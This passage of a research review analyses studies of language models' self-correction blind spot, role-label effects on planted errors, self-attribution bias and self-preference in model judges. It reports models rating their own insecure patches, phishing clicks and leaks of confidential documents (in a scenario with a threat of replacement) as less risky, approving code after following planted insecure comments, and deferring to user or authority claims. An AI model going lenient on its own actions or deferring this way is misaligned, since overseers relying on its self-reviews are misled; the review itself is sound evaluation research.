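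Another problem is that the formula compares totals, whereas the argument about knowledge applies to individual errors. Suppose a model corrects 60 of 100 errors when they are in the user's message and 30 when they are in its own turn. The blind spot is 50%, whichever errors make up the 30. If all 30 are among the 60, the model failed to correct 30 errors in its own turn that it corrected in the user's message. If only 20 are among the 60, it failed to correct 40 such errors.

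### Adding the word "Wait"

Tsui also tried adding the word "Wait" after the planted error in the model's turn and letting the model continue. He got the idea from reasoning models, several of which often start with a correction marker when they continue from an error. The model's parameters stay the same, the error stays in the model's turn, and there is no new message.

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% and raised accuracy on errors in the model's own turn by 156%. Across the three datasets, Qwen3-32B went from correcting 4.5% of these errors to 79.3%, and DeepSeek-V3 went from 56.7% to 90.2%. "But" and "However" also helped, but less than "Wait".

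The results for PRM800K-SC show how much the effect varies. The last two columns of the table below apply the formula to the accuracies with and without "Wait". All figures are percentages.

| Model | External accuracy | Internal accuracy | Internal accuracy with "Wait" | Blind spot | Blind spot with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5 | 47.5 | 77.2 | 39 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.5 | 25.4 | 69.6 | 64 | 1 |
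| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.9 | 24.6 | 46.0 | 32 | −28 |
| Phi-4 | 71.4 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 87 | 54 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 49.6 | 1.6 | 27.0 | 97 | 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1 | 2.0 | 19.4 | 89 | −7 |
| Average of all 14 models | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 | 69 | 17 |

One word removed nearly the whole gap for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-14B. Phi-4 more than tripled its accuracy but still reached less than half its accuracy on the user's errors. The average blind spot on this dataset fell by about three-quarters, less than the 89.3% fall across all three datasets. Negative values for two of the Llama models account for part of the fall on this dataset.

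Those negative values show that accuracy on external errors does not fully measure what a model can correct. With "Wait", Llama-3.3-70B corrected about 206 of the 448 errors in its own turn, but it corrected only about 161 when they were in the user's message. It therefore left at least 45 errors uncorrected for the user that it was able to correct. It may have accepted some of the user's working out of deference, or "Wait" may have led it to work more carefully than it would in an ordinary reply. Claude 3.5 Haiku's 82.2% on SCLI5 suggests the same limitation, since a model that solves most grade-school maths problems presumably knows the alphabet.

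Tsui concludes that the models have a latent ability to correct these errors, which is convincing for most of them. The models produced the corrections themselves, and "Wait" contains no information about where an error is or what the right answer might be. But it does hint that something is wrong, because in ordinary text the word tends to come before a change of mind.

The hint was also accurate every time, because every item in the benchmark contains an error. The results therefore don't show how many correct answers would become wrong if a developer added "Wait" to every reply.

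### More than the author changes

Tsui describes the two conditions as identical apart from the role header. They do use the same words, but moving the header changes the model's situation in other ways.

In the external condition, the user's message ends after the error and the software opens a new turn for the model. In the internal condition, the model is already in the middle of its turn. The conditions therefore differ both in whose turn contains the error and in whether the model is starting a new turn. A model starting a reply has to write something, while one that has just reached the end of "The answer is 3." can stop. The gap could come from the model treating the error as its own, from its not starting a new turn, or from both. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't vary the two separately.

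Putting the error in the user's message also gives the model a reason to respond to it. Someone who sends a maths problem with a full attempt at a solution, ending in "That gives me 2 x 60 x 60 x 1 = 7200 ways", most likely wants to know whether it is right, and a model trained to be helpful will tend to check it. In the internal condition, the user has asked only for an answer, and one is already there, so nothing similar prompts the model to check.

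Adding "Wait" removes most of the gap, even though the error stays in the model's turn and no new turn begins. This suggests that prompting a model to look again matters a good deal. The assistant role doesn't prevent the model from correcting an error once it is prompted, but role may still have an effect that a strong enough prompt could overcome. Tsui's steering experiments, which change the model's internal activity directly, provide separate evidence that role contributes.

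A smaller difference is in the judge's instructions. For internal errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash read that the model had received a wrong answer or a wrong step and had to correct itself, then judged whether it had "finally provided" the right answer. For external errors, it judged whether the reply "contains" the right answer. A reply that mentions the right answer but settles on another could pass the second test and fail the first. The agreement between the three judges doesn't address this, because it tests the choice of judge rather than the wording. Still, the wording could hardly explain a difference as large as 9.6% against 99.6%.

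### How far the claim extends

In the abstract of the 2025 version, Tsui wrote that models fail to correct errors "in their own outputs". In the latest version, he explicitly limits his claims to the text's conversational role, not its authorship. This limit is right because he measured how a model treats text under the assistant header.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) proposes a mathematical theory of the blind spot, based on how an error's influence spreads through a model's later steps. It starts from Tsui's finding and aims to explain why generating a token suppresses the ability to detect that the token is wrong. But the planted-error results can't show that generating a token has this effect, because the tested models had not generated the errors. The paper also describes the external source as a user or a tool, whereas Tsui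 compared the model's turn only with the user's.

Tsui also warns that the 64.5% figure is specific to his controlled design and does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use. That rate would depend on how often models make errors, what kinds they make, and how many they could correct at all. In his separate test, models caught only about 4 to 11% of genuine errors when they appeared in a user's message.

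A cleaner test of the effect of role would put the same wrong claim in a finished message, change only whether the message is labeled as coming from the model, a user or a tool, and have the model start a new turn each time. The model would then have the same opportunity to respond in every case.

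## Changing only the label on a wrong claim

In Tsui's benchmark, the model started a new reply when the error was in the user's message but not when it was in the model's own turn, so the two conditions differed in more than the label. Chen and colleagues removed that difference. They left a wrong claim in the model's working, repeated it word for word under various role labels, and ended every conversation with the same instruction to check the reasoning, so the model always started a new reply. Most models openly rejected the claim far more often when the copy appeared under someone else's label, but their final answers barely improved.

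### Five ways to present one claim

The models worked as agents and wrote their intermediate reasoning in a marked thought block inside the assistant's turn. The experimenters planted a wrong claim in that block, such as 5 × 16 = 96. Later they added an audit instruction, telling the model to review its reasoning, point out any intermediate result that looked wrong, and fix it before answering.

In the baseline condition, the model saw only the thought block and the audit instruction. In the other four, a message repeating the claim came between them:

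- a user message containing only the claim
- a user message with "Wait," before the claim
- a response from a calculator tool
- a system message with the claim between memory tags, as if it came from the agent's stored notes

A checksum confirmed that each copy matched the original exactly. The name "relabelling" is slightly misleading, since the original claim stays in the thought block and so appears twice in the model's input.

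Chen and colleagues tested nine models on three kinds of task, in 12 combinations: grade-school arithmetic, generated puzzles about the order of five items, and multiple-choice logical deduction questions from an existing benchmark. In the generated puzzles, the wrong claim was about two non-adjacent items, so the model could check it only by reasoning through several steps.

They selected tasks on which models had failed, so the results don't show how often models leave such errors uncorrected in ordinary use. In discussing limitations, they say the model had not named the error in these tasks when given only the audit instruction. That can't be literally true of the reported runs, where baseline correction rates reach 76.7%.

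Each combination had 30 tasks, except that usage limits reduced the number for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With 30 tasks, a single task changes a rate by 3.3 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the tested models, judged whether each reply named the wrong claim and rejected it. Llama-3.3-70B also judged 200 of the replies and agreed with Qwen on 92.5% of them. In 14 of the 15 disagreements, Qwen had counted a correction and Llama had not.

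### Gains in 10 of 12 settings

The table gives the baseline rate of explicit correction in percent, then the gain in percentage points when the claim also appeared under another label. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

| Model and task | Baseline | User, with "Wait" | User | Tool | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 16.7 | +23.3* | +26.7* | +26.7* | +53.3* |
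| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0.0 | +56.7* | +60.0* | +3.3 | +86.7* |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 76.7 | +6.7 | +16.7 | +3.3 | +16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, generated logic | 0.0 | +70.0* | +80.0* | +56.7* | +63.3* |
| Llama-3.3-70B, generated logic | 0.0 | +60.0* | +93.3* | +26.7* | +76.7* |
| Qwen2.5-72B, benchmark logic | 66.7 | +10.0 | +6.7 | +16.7 | +13.3 |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40.0 | +20.0 | +50.0* | +46.7* | +43.3* |
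| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53.3 | +40.0* | +40.0* | +36.7* | +40.0* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, maths | 66.7 | +6.7 | +6.7 | 0.0 | +23.3* |
| Gemma-3-12B, maths | 30.0 | +63.3* | +66.7* | not applicable | +66.7* |
| Phi-4-14B, maths | 20.0 | +66.7* | +73.3* | +73.3* | +80.0* |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, maths | 53.3 | +3.3 | −3.3 | 0.0 | +30.0* |

At least one label produced a significant gain in 10 of the 12 settings, and the largest gain in each ranged from 23.3 to 93.3 points. In nine settings, at least one gain remained significant after correction for 48 comparisons.

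The two exceptions had little room to improve. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B already rejected the claim in 76.7% of baseline trials, so it could gain at most 23.3 points. Qwen2.5-72B started at 66.7% on the benchmark logic questions, where Chen and colleagues think the answer options helped it notice errors by elimination. High baselines may not fully explain the exceptions, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also started at 66.7% and gained 23.3 points from a memory entry, although that gain was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 30 tasks, the test could easily miss a moderate gain.

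The effect also varied a lot between labels. A memory entry worked best on most of the maths sets, and a user message worked best on the generated logic puzzles. On maths, Llama-3.3-70B rejected the claim in 60.0% of trials when it appeared in a user message but in only 3.3% when it appeared as calculator output. Adding "Wait" to the user message rarely helped and made it less effective in eight of the 12 settings.

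### Repetition, markings and wording

A second copy of the claim could help simply because it repeats the claim just before the audit instruction. To test this, Chen and colleagues put the second copy in another thought block at the same point in the conversation. Qwen2.5-72B then rejected the claim in 23.3% of trials on the maths problems, which was 6.7 percentage points above its baseline but not a significant gain. It rejected the claim in 70.0% of trials when the second copy was in a memory entry.

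They also tried marking off the claim without giving it a role, using plain brackets, a prefix, and a pair of tags that named no source. These raised Qwen's rate from 16.7% to between 33.3% and 40.0%. The full memory entry again reached 70.0%, and they attribute the remaining gain to the role label.

Another of their controls makes that attribution doubtful. They kept the claim in a system message and changed only the word in the tags:

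| Word in the tags | Explicit correction |
|---|---|
| memory | 70.0% |
| retrieved | 63.3% |
| context | 53.3% |
| reference | 53.3% |
| note | 50.0% |
| xqzy (a nonsense word) | 30.0% |

The system role with a nonsense word in the tags did no better than brackets with no role, so much of the gain from the memory entry came from the meaning of the word "memory". A plain user message, which has a role but no tag, reached 43.3%, only one task more than the best marking without a role. The role by itself seems to have had a fairly small effect for Qwen on maths. It may matter more for Llama-3.3-70B, which went from 0% to 60.0% with a plain user message, but the comparison with brackets and other markings covers only Qwen.

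Prompts that told the model to distrust its own reasoning but did not repeat the claim did not produce a similar gain. Correction rates with these prompts ranged from 0% to 23.3%.

The gain from a memory entry depended heavily on the wording of the audit instruction. Across five versions, the gain was 53.3, 6.7, 40.0, 26.7 and 30.0 points, an average of 31.3. The headline result comes from the main experiment, which used the version with the largest gain. The version with the smallest gain asked the model to point out any wrong value "by name", and Chen and colleagues argue that this phrase partly had the same effect as the label. That could explain why the baseline rose to 33.3% under this version, but not why the rate with a memory entry was only 40.0%, down from 70.0%. Another version also asked the model to name any mistake, yet the memory entry still added 26.7 points.

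Qwen's rates also varied between runs. Five repeats of the baseline with some randomness in token choice averaged 16.0%, close to the original 16.7%. But in a later batch with nominally the same settings as the main experiment, the baseline was 30.0% and the memory rate was 80.0%, so the gap between the two conditions was more stable than either rate.

### Silent recomputation

A model that never mentions the wrong claim may still get the right answer. Chen and colleagues checked for this by scoring the two largest open models' final answers to the maths problems. All figures are percentages.

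| Model | Condition | Names and rejects the claim | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Baseline | 16.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | User, with "Wait" | 40.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | User | 43.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Tool | 43.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Memory | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Baseline | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | User, with "Wait" | 56.7 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | User | 60.0 | 80.0 |
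| Llama-3.3-70B | Tool | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Memory | 86.7 | 56.7 |

At baseline, Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the planted claim as wrong but still reached the right answer on 21 of 30 problems, evidently by recalculating the correct value. Relabelling made both models much more likely to flag the claim, but it did not significantly change how often either got the right answer.

Llama explicitly corrected the error most often when the wrong claim was labeled a memory entry, but its accuracy was lowest there. Its accuracy was highest when the claim was labeled a calculator response, even though it almost never mentioned the error. The 13.3-point drop in accuracy with a memory entry could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that openly commits to a replacement value sometimes picks a wrong one and sticks with it.

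This helps reconcile their results with Tsui's. He scored final answers and found that adding "Wait" to the model's own turn removed most of the gap. The audit instruction also prompts the model to check, and at baseline both models usually reached the right answer. But the instruction did not reliably get them to say openly that the earlier line was wrong. The blind spot in this experiment is therefore mostly a failure to report an error rather than a failure to reach the right answer despite it.

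Having the model revise its work doesn't necessarily close that gap. With the prompts from *Self-Refine*, Qwen's rate of explicit correction fell from 30.0% to 6.7% and Llama's from 3.3% to 0%. Chen and colleagues report that the models solved the problem again and reached correct answers without naming the wrong value. GPT-4o's rate, by contrast, rose from 31.6% to 63.2%.

When a model recomputes an answer without commenting on the earlier one, we can't tell whether it noticed a conflict. It may have compared 96 with 80 and not mentioned the difference, or it may have calculated 80 without going back to the earlier line.

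### Why the label matters

Chen and colleagues trace the lack of addressability (the model's inability to single out a claim in its own thoughts and reject it) to training. Models get much more practice responding to users, systems and tools than to their own thought blocks. When told to audit its reasoning, a model therefore falls back on the more familiar task of solving the problem again. Repeating the claim in an external message turns it into an assertion the model can dispute.

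A simpler explanation is that models can dispute their own claims but usually don't, because training has mainly taught them to reply to others. A user's claim seems to call for a comment in a way that a line in the model's own reasoning does not. Both explanations start from the same facts about training and predict the main result. They differ on whether the model could reject a claim in its own reasoning if prompted to comment on it.

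The results suggest that most of these models can reject the planted claim but rarely do. At baseline, with no external copy, Claude Sonnet 4 explicitly rejected it in 53.3% of trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in every trial, though usage limits allowed only 10 to 13 trials per condition. Chen and colleagues accept that their account applies mainly to models that were not trained to reason at length. Even Qwen2.5-72B doubled its baseline rate when the audit instruction was reworded.

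The brackets are better evidence for addressability. They more than doubled Qwen's correction rate without suggesting that anyone else had made the claim, so a habit of replying to others doesn't explain the increase. Nor does it explain why Llama almost never commented on the calculator's wrong result, unless models learn to use tool results without discussing them.

A direct test would be to mark the claim inside the thought block and ask the model about the marked passage. If the model then rejected the claim, it could have addressed it all along and lacked only a reason to mention it. Chen and colleagues proposed such an experiment but did not run one.

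The external copy may also have helped by showing the model where to look. At baseline, the model has to search all of its reasoning for a mistake. In the other conditions, one line is repeated just before the model is asked to find a mistake, and that line is always wrong. Tyen and colleagues found that models correct errors much better when told where the errors are. Repeating the same line in the thought block had little effect, which partly rules out this explanation. But a repeated line in the model's own thought block is a weaker hint than a user message containing only that line.

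Every repeated claim was wrong, so a model that rejected all of them would have scored 100%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not relabel correct claims, so the false-alarm rate (how often a model calls a correct claim an error) is unknown. Anyone who wanted to use relabelling to find errors in an agent's work would need to know that rate first.

### Adopting a false claim

Chen and colleagues also tested whether an external label could make a model accept a false claim. They took problems that the model already solved, inserted a false claim as a user message, tool response or memory entry, and counted how often the model adopted it in its final answer. Across five experiments with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, the rate never exceeded 3.3%, or one problem in 30. The models made errors at about the same rate with no inserted claim.

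They contrast this with an adoption rate of about 83% for claims in the model's own thought block, but the two figures do not seem to measure the same thing. The 83% applies to Qwen2.5-72B on maths, and it matches the share of baseline trials in which Qwen did not explicitly reject the claim. Qwen's final answer was right in 76.7% of the baseline trials, so if adoption means ending with the false claim as the answer, Qwen can have adopted its own claim in at most 23.3% of them. One set of problems was also selected for failure and the other for success. A real asymmetry may exist, but it is probably much smaller than 83% against 3.3%.

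The resistance to external claims also depended on the instructions. A single sentence telling Qwen to treat the memory entry as true and not to verify it raised the adoption rate from 3.3% to 70.0%. Telling Qwen to verify the entry before using it left the rate at 3.3%.

Other experiments have found models much easier to mislead. Kumar (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note from a supposedly verified source that endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, a single note overturned 45 to 88% of previously correct answers, and more authoritative-sounding notes had a larger effect. The 3.3% therefore applies to a bare claim made with a request to look for errors, not to tool results or stored memories in general.

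### Trusting the user and correcting the user

In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (2026), which Chen and colleagues cite, Pan, Fan and colleagues found that most instruction-tuned models trust what a user has said about something over what the assistant has said about it. This preference, called user-assistant bias, may seem odd if models also readily correct users' mistakes.

The two findings are compatible because the models had different tasks. The work on user-assistant bias measured which statement the model relied on when the user and the assistant contradicted each other. If the model can't check either statement, it may have only the source to judge by. In the relabelling experiment, the user's message repeated the claim in the model's own thoughts, so favouring the user could not settle whether the claim was right. The model could check it by doing the arithmetic, and the audit prompt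 included an instruction to look for mistakes. In both cases, the user's statements influence the reply more than the model's earlier text does. That influence can lead to agreement or correction, depending on what the model can check and what the prompt instructs it to do.

A model may defer to the user even when it can check the claim. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), when a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%, even though the models could often answer correctly without the suggestion. The drop was largest for LLaMA 2, and GPT-4 was the most robust. The users offered an opinion rather than asking for an audit, which probably made agreement more likely.

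External sources also influence a model in different ways. Kumar found that some changes to a model's internal activity could suppress its deference to a verified source much more than its agreement with a user, and others could do the opposite. This makes it less surprising that Llama rejected a user's wrong claim but didn't reject the same claim from a calculator. A comparison between the model's turn and the user's turn, such as Tsui's, measures the gap only for users, and the gap for tools or stored notes could be quite different.

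## Models rating their own work inside and outside the conversation

The experiments so far tested whether a model corrects or rejects a wrong claim. Developers often want a model to rate a whole piece of work instead, for example by judging how likely a code change is to be correct or how risky an action is. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these ratings depend on where the work appears in the conversation. Models tended to rate the same work as more correct or less risky when it was in their own turn than when it was in a user's message. This tendency, called self-attribution bias, was strongest when the model had actually written the work.

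### Three places to ask for a rating

Suppose a model has written a patch, a set of changes to a program that should fix a reported fault. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating in three formats:

- In the same-turn format, one request tells the model to write a patch and then rate it, so the rating comes later in the same reply.
- In the next-turn format, the patch is in an earlier assistant turn, and a new user message asks the model to rate it.
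- In the baseline format, a fresh context presents the patch in the user's message as a proposed solution and asks for a rating.

All three formats ask the model for a judgment, and the next-turn format, like the baseline, gives it a new turn to reply in. This avoids two problems with Tsui's comparison, where a model could stop after an error in its own turn and where only the user's message gave it a reason to check.

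The experimenters varied authorship separately from format. Some patches were on-policy, and others were off-policy patches that the experimenters prefilled into the model's turn. In the next-turn format, they prefilled the on-policy patches too, reusing a patch the model had written earlier but leaving out the reasoning that had led to it.

The study reports on ten models, though it lists eleven. They include Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, and several of OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss models. All are behind the current frontier.

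### The coding and computer-use tasks

For code correctness, the models tried to fix faults from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in software projects. Khullar and colleagues chose faults that a weaker Llama model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be plausible. The projects' tests determined whether each patch worked.

To test judgments of code risk, the researchers planted comments in the code that looked like notes from its maintainers and encouraged insecure programming, such as unsafe database queries. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed this advice. The model then rated each patch's security risk or decided whether to approve it.

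One computer-use test had 200 fixed scenarios in which all actions were off-policy. Half involved phishing or scam emails, and the rest included malware pop-ups and legitimate system notifications. In an on-policy test, the model handled a company's email under threat of replacement and had the option to forward confidential documents to outsiders.

### Separating correct patches from incorrect ones

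AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well ratings separate two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding one point to every rating would not change it.

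On patches the model had written itself, the AUROC was 0.99 at baseline, 0.89 in the same-turn format and 0.92 in the next-turn format. The ratings therefore put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order at baseline, 11 in the same turn and 8 in the next turn.

AUROC fell because GPT-5, when rating its own patches, inflated the ratings of incorrect patches more than those of correct ones. Some of this difference could be a ceiling effect, since a patch that already has a 9 can gain only one point. Either way, the ratings became less reliable for incorrect patches, which a review is supposed to catch.

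With off-policy patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and next-turn formats. A developer who tested a reviewer only on other models' patches would therefore miss the problem. But this comparison may not have used the same rater throughout. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater, whereas in the figure it refers to, GPT-5 rates its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's. If the figure is right, the off-policy result comes from a different rater than the on-policy result. This doubt doesn't affect the drop from the 0.99 baseline, which compares formats on the model's own patches.

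### Insecure patches and leaked documents

In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Approval rose most in the next-turn format. The fivefold increase is relative, so it could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, which would have very different consequences. Every patch in this set was also insecure, so a model that became more willing to approve patches of any kind would produce the same result.

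In the email test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 at baseline, but 0 when the action was its own. These reversals were rare, and reversals in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer.

In the computer-use comparison, the model judges an action that someone might take at baseline and one that has already happened in the other formats, so the formats differ in more than the position of the action. Khullar and colleagues also left out cases in which the model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action or replaced the action with a safer one. Some of these refusals probably came from models that recognised the danger, so leaving them out could make the remaining ratings look more lenient.

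The effect appears even when a model didn't choose the action itself. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, apparently an earlier version of the study, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the experimenters forced them to click it than when they judged the click in isolation.

### Position and explicit statements

To test explicit attribution, Khullar and colleagues kept an insecure patch in the user's message and changed only what the prompt said about its author. One version said the model had written it, another said a different model had, and a third named no author. Each model's average risk ratings for the three versions were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. When the patch instead appeared as the model's own earlier output in the conversation, the model's risk ratings fell well below that range.

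So position had a much larger effect than a statement of authorship. One possible reason is that the two cues conflicted. When a user says "you wrote this" about text in their own message, nothing else in the conversation supports the claim. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the text were in the model's turn and the user said that another model had written it.

Research on changes of mind suggests that such a statement can matter. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city. A follow-up prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". In some cases, the prompt also included advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. The first model could then keep or change its answer.

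Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when it couldn't see its first answer, but in only 13.1% when it could. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were chance, since a model that answers again may pick the other option. But seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence, even though it provided no new evidence. When the model received no advice, its confidence was almost exactly right if the answer was hidden and about 21 percentage points too high if it was visible.

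When the prompt said that the original answer came from a different model, the effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. A statement about who wrote the text may therefore be able to cancel a model's bias towards text that appears to be its own, even if it can't easily create such a bias towards text from the user. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different tasks and models.

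Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model was just copying its earlier answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Averaged over the different kinds of advice, the model abandoned this planted answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answer when that was visible. A model can therefore often correct an obvious planted error in its own turn if a new message invites it to reconsider. This fits Tsui's finding that the word "Wait" removes most of the blind spot.

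### When the model really wrote it

Khullar and colleagues had each model rate its own patches and those of every other model. The gap between baseline and next-turn ratings was largest when a model rated its own patches and often vanished when it rated another model's. The next-turn prompt alone therefore can't explain the higher ratings, because it would raise them no matter which model wrote the patch.

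The on-policy patches in the next-turn format were prefilled, so writing them can't explain the difference. Some property of the text itself must matter, most likely its familiarity. Role and familiarity also combined in Asvin G. and Lindsey's entropy measurements, but no one has shown that familiarity causes the lenient ratings.

A model might also be lenient because it finds its own kind of mistake convincing. This alone can't explain the results, since in a fresh context the same model separated its correct patches from its incorrect ones almost perfectly.

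Tsui found a large blind spot for errors the models had not written, whereas the rating bias was weak on other models' patches. The difference probably comes from the request to rate. Tsui did not tell the models to check their own turns, but every rating prompt did, and most of the effect of role on text the model had not written seems to have disappeared. If so, the blind spot is partly a failure to start checking, and the leniency that remains after a prompt to check depends largely on whether the model wrote the text.

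The pattern has exceptions. The fixed computer-use scenarios produced clear shifts towards lower risk ratings, even though the models had not chosen the actions. But with essays about ethical dilemmas, which were also off-policy, seven of ten models gave higher harm ratings on average when the essay appeared to be their own. Gemma 3 27B's average rating rose by 2.42 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell by 0.74. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that shifts in the model's favour were more common on these essays.

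Models answering multiple-choice questions rated every option, chose one, and then rated every option again. They tended to rate the option they had chosen higher the second time. Some questions had no right answer, which let the researchers test for the effect when knowledge could not justify the choice.

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated risky code, a larger budget of hidden reasoning tokens did not consistently reduce the bias. Longer reasoning did weaken the bias in some cases, and Khullar and colleagues suggest this happens because the interaction becomes less on-policy. Reasoning models have a small blind spot on Tsui's benchmark, but that benchmark measures whether they correct errors without being asked, not how they rate them.

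### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own text over someone else's. It is easy to confuse with self-attribution bias, which is tested by keeping the text the same and changing how the conversation presents it. A self-preference test uses two different texts, so the model may prefer its own because of its style or because that text is better.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compared summaries of news articles without being told who had written them, and all three favoured their own. GPT-4 correctly identified which of two summaries was its own 73.5% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to make them better or worse at recognising their own summaries. Models that were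 better at this also preferred their own summaries more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear.

Panickssery and colleagues accept that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. They also labelled each summary with its source, and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for these models on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

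Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that models may favor their own outputs because the text is familiar, even if they don't recognize it as their own. They used pairs of chatbot replies that people had already compared. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other one. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested.

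Wataoka and colleagues then examined perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Most of the models they could test favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, and the effect was similar whether or not the model had written the reply. Since a model's own text tends to have low perplexity, this could produce self-preference even if the model doesn't recognise the text as its own. They could not get perplexity values for GPT-4, which had the largest bias, so the explanation remains untested on that model.

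### Whether the preference is deserved

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on maths, factual and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, its choice was correct about 97% of the time.

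When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time on maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models generally chose their own answer more often in such cases, although they gave fewer wrong answers overall.

The 86% doesn't necessarily show favouritism, because a model that misunderstood a problem when solving it will often misunderstand it in the same way when judging the solution. To separate the two explanations, you'd need to know how often the model chooses the same wrong answer when another model wrote it. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced these errors, perhaps because it let the model solve the problem again.

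Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that models favor their own outputs even when the criteria are objective. The judge models decided whether an output met individual requirements, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test, and a program determined the correct verdict. On the coding benchmark, when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly mark it as passing if it had written the code itself as it was if an unrelated model had.

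The factor of 20 looks more dramatic than it is because it compares error rates, and GPT-5 was right on 97% of all verdicts. GPT-5 also fails mainly on tests that are hard for it, whereas weaker models also fail on easier tests, where mistakes are easier to spot. On the instruction-following benchmark, GPT-5's ratio was only 1.47, with a confidence interval that included 1, the value for no self-preference. More reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on that benchmark.

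Self-preference was much weaker when judges rated each output separately than when they compared two outputs side by side. Pombal and colleagues think a direct comparison may help a model identify its own work, an ability they found was related to self-preference.

### Labels without familiar text

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having models judge selections of story elements instead of text. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same models then rated the selections on four seven-point scales. Each model's choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

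Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average ratings. This apparent self-preference disappeared when Chae and colleagues accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same ratings. With those two included, the same analysis found a preference of 0.18 points, but an analysis that let the effect vary between judges found no significant preference. They also cite Roytburg and colleagues, who attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on difficult questions.

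They then labelled selections of matched quality as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of the selection's actual source. Six judges raised their ratings when a selection was labelled as their own and lowered them when it was labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its ratings, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

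Explicit labels may have a modest effect in both studies, which would reconcile this result with the finding that explicit attribution has little effect. A difference of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale is about 7% of the range, and half a point on Khullar's ten-point scale is 5%. Chae and colleagues may have been able to detect such a small effect because they collected 4,800 ratings. The type of task may matter too, since the quality of a set of story elements is largely a matter of opinion. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall ratings by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility ratings.

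### Open questions about the comparison

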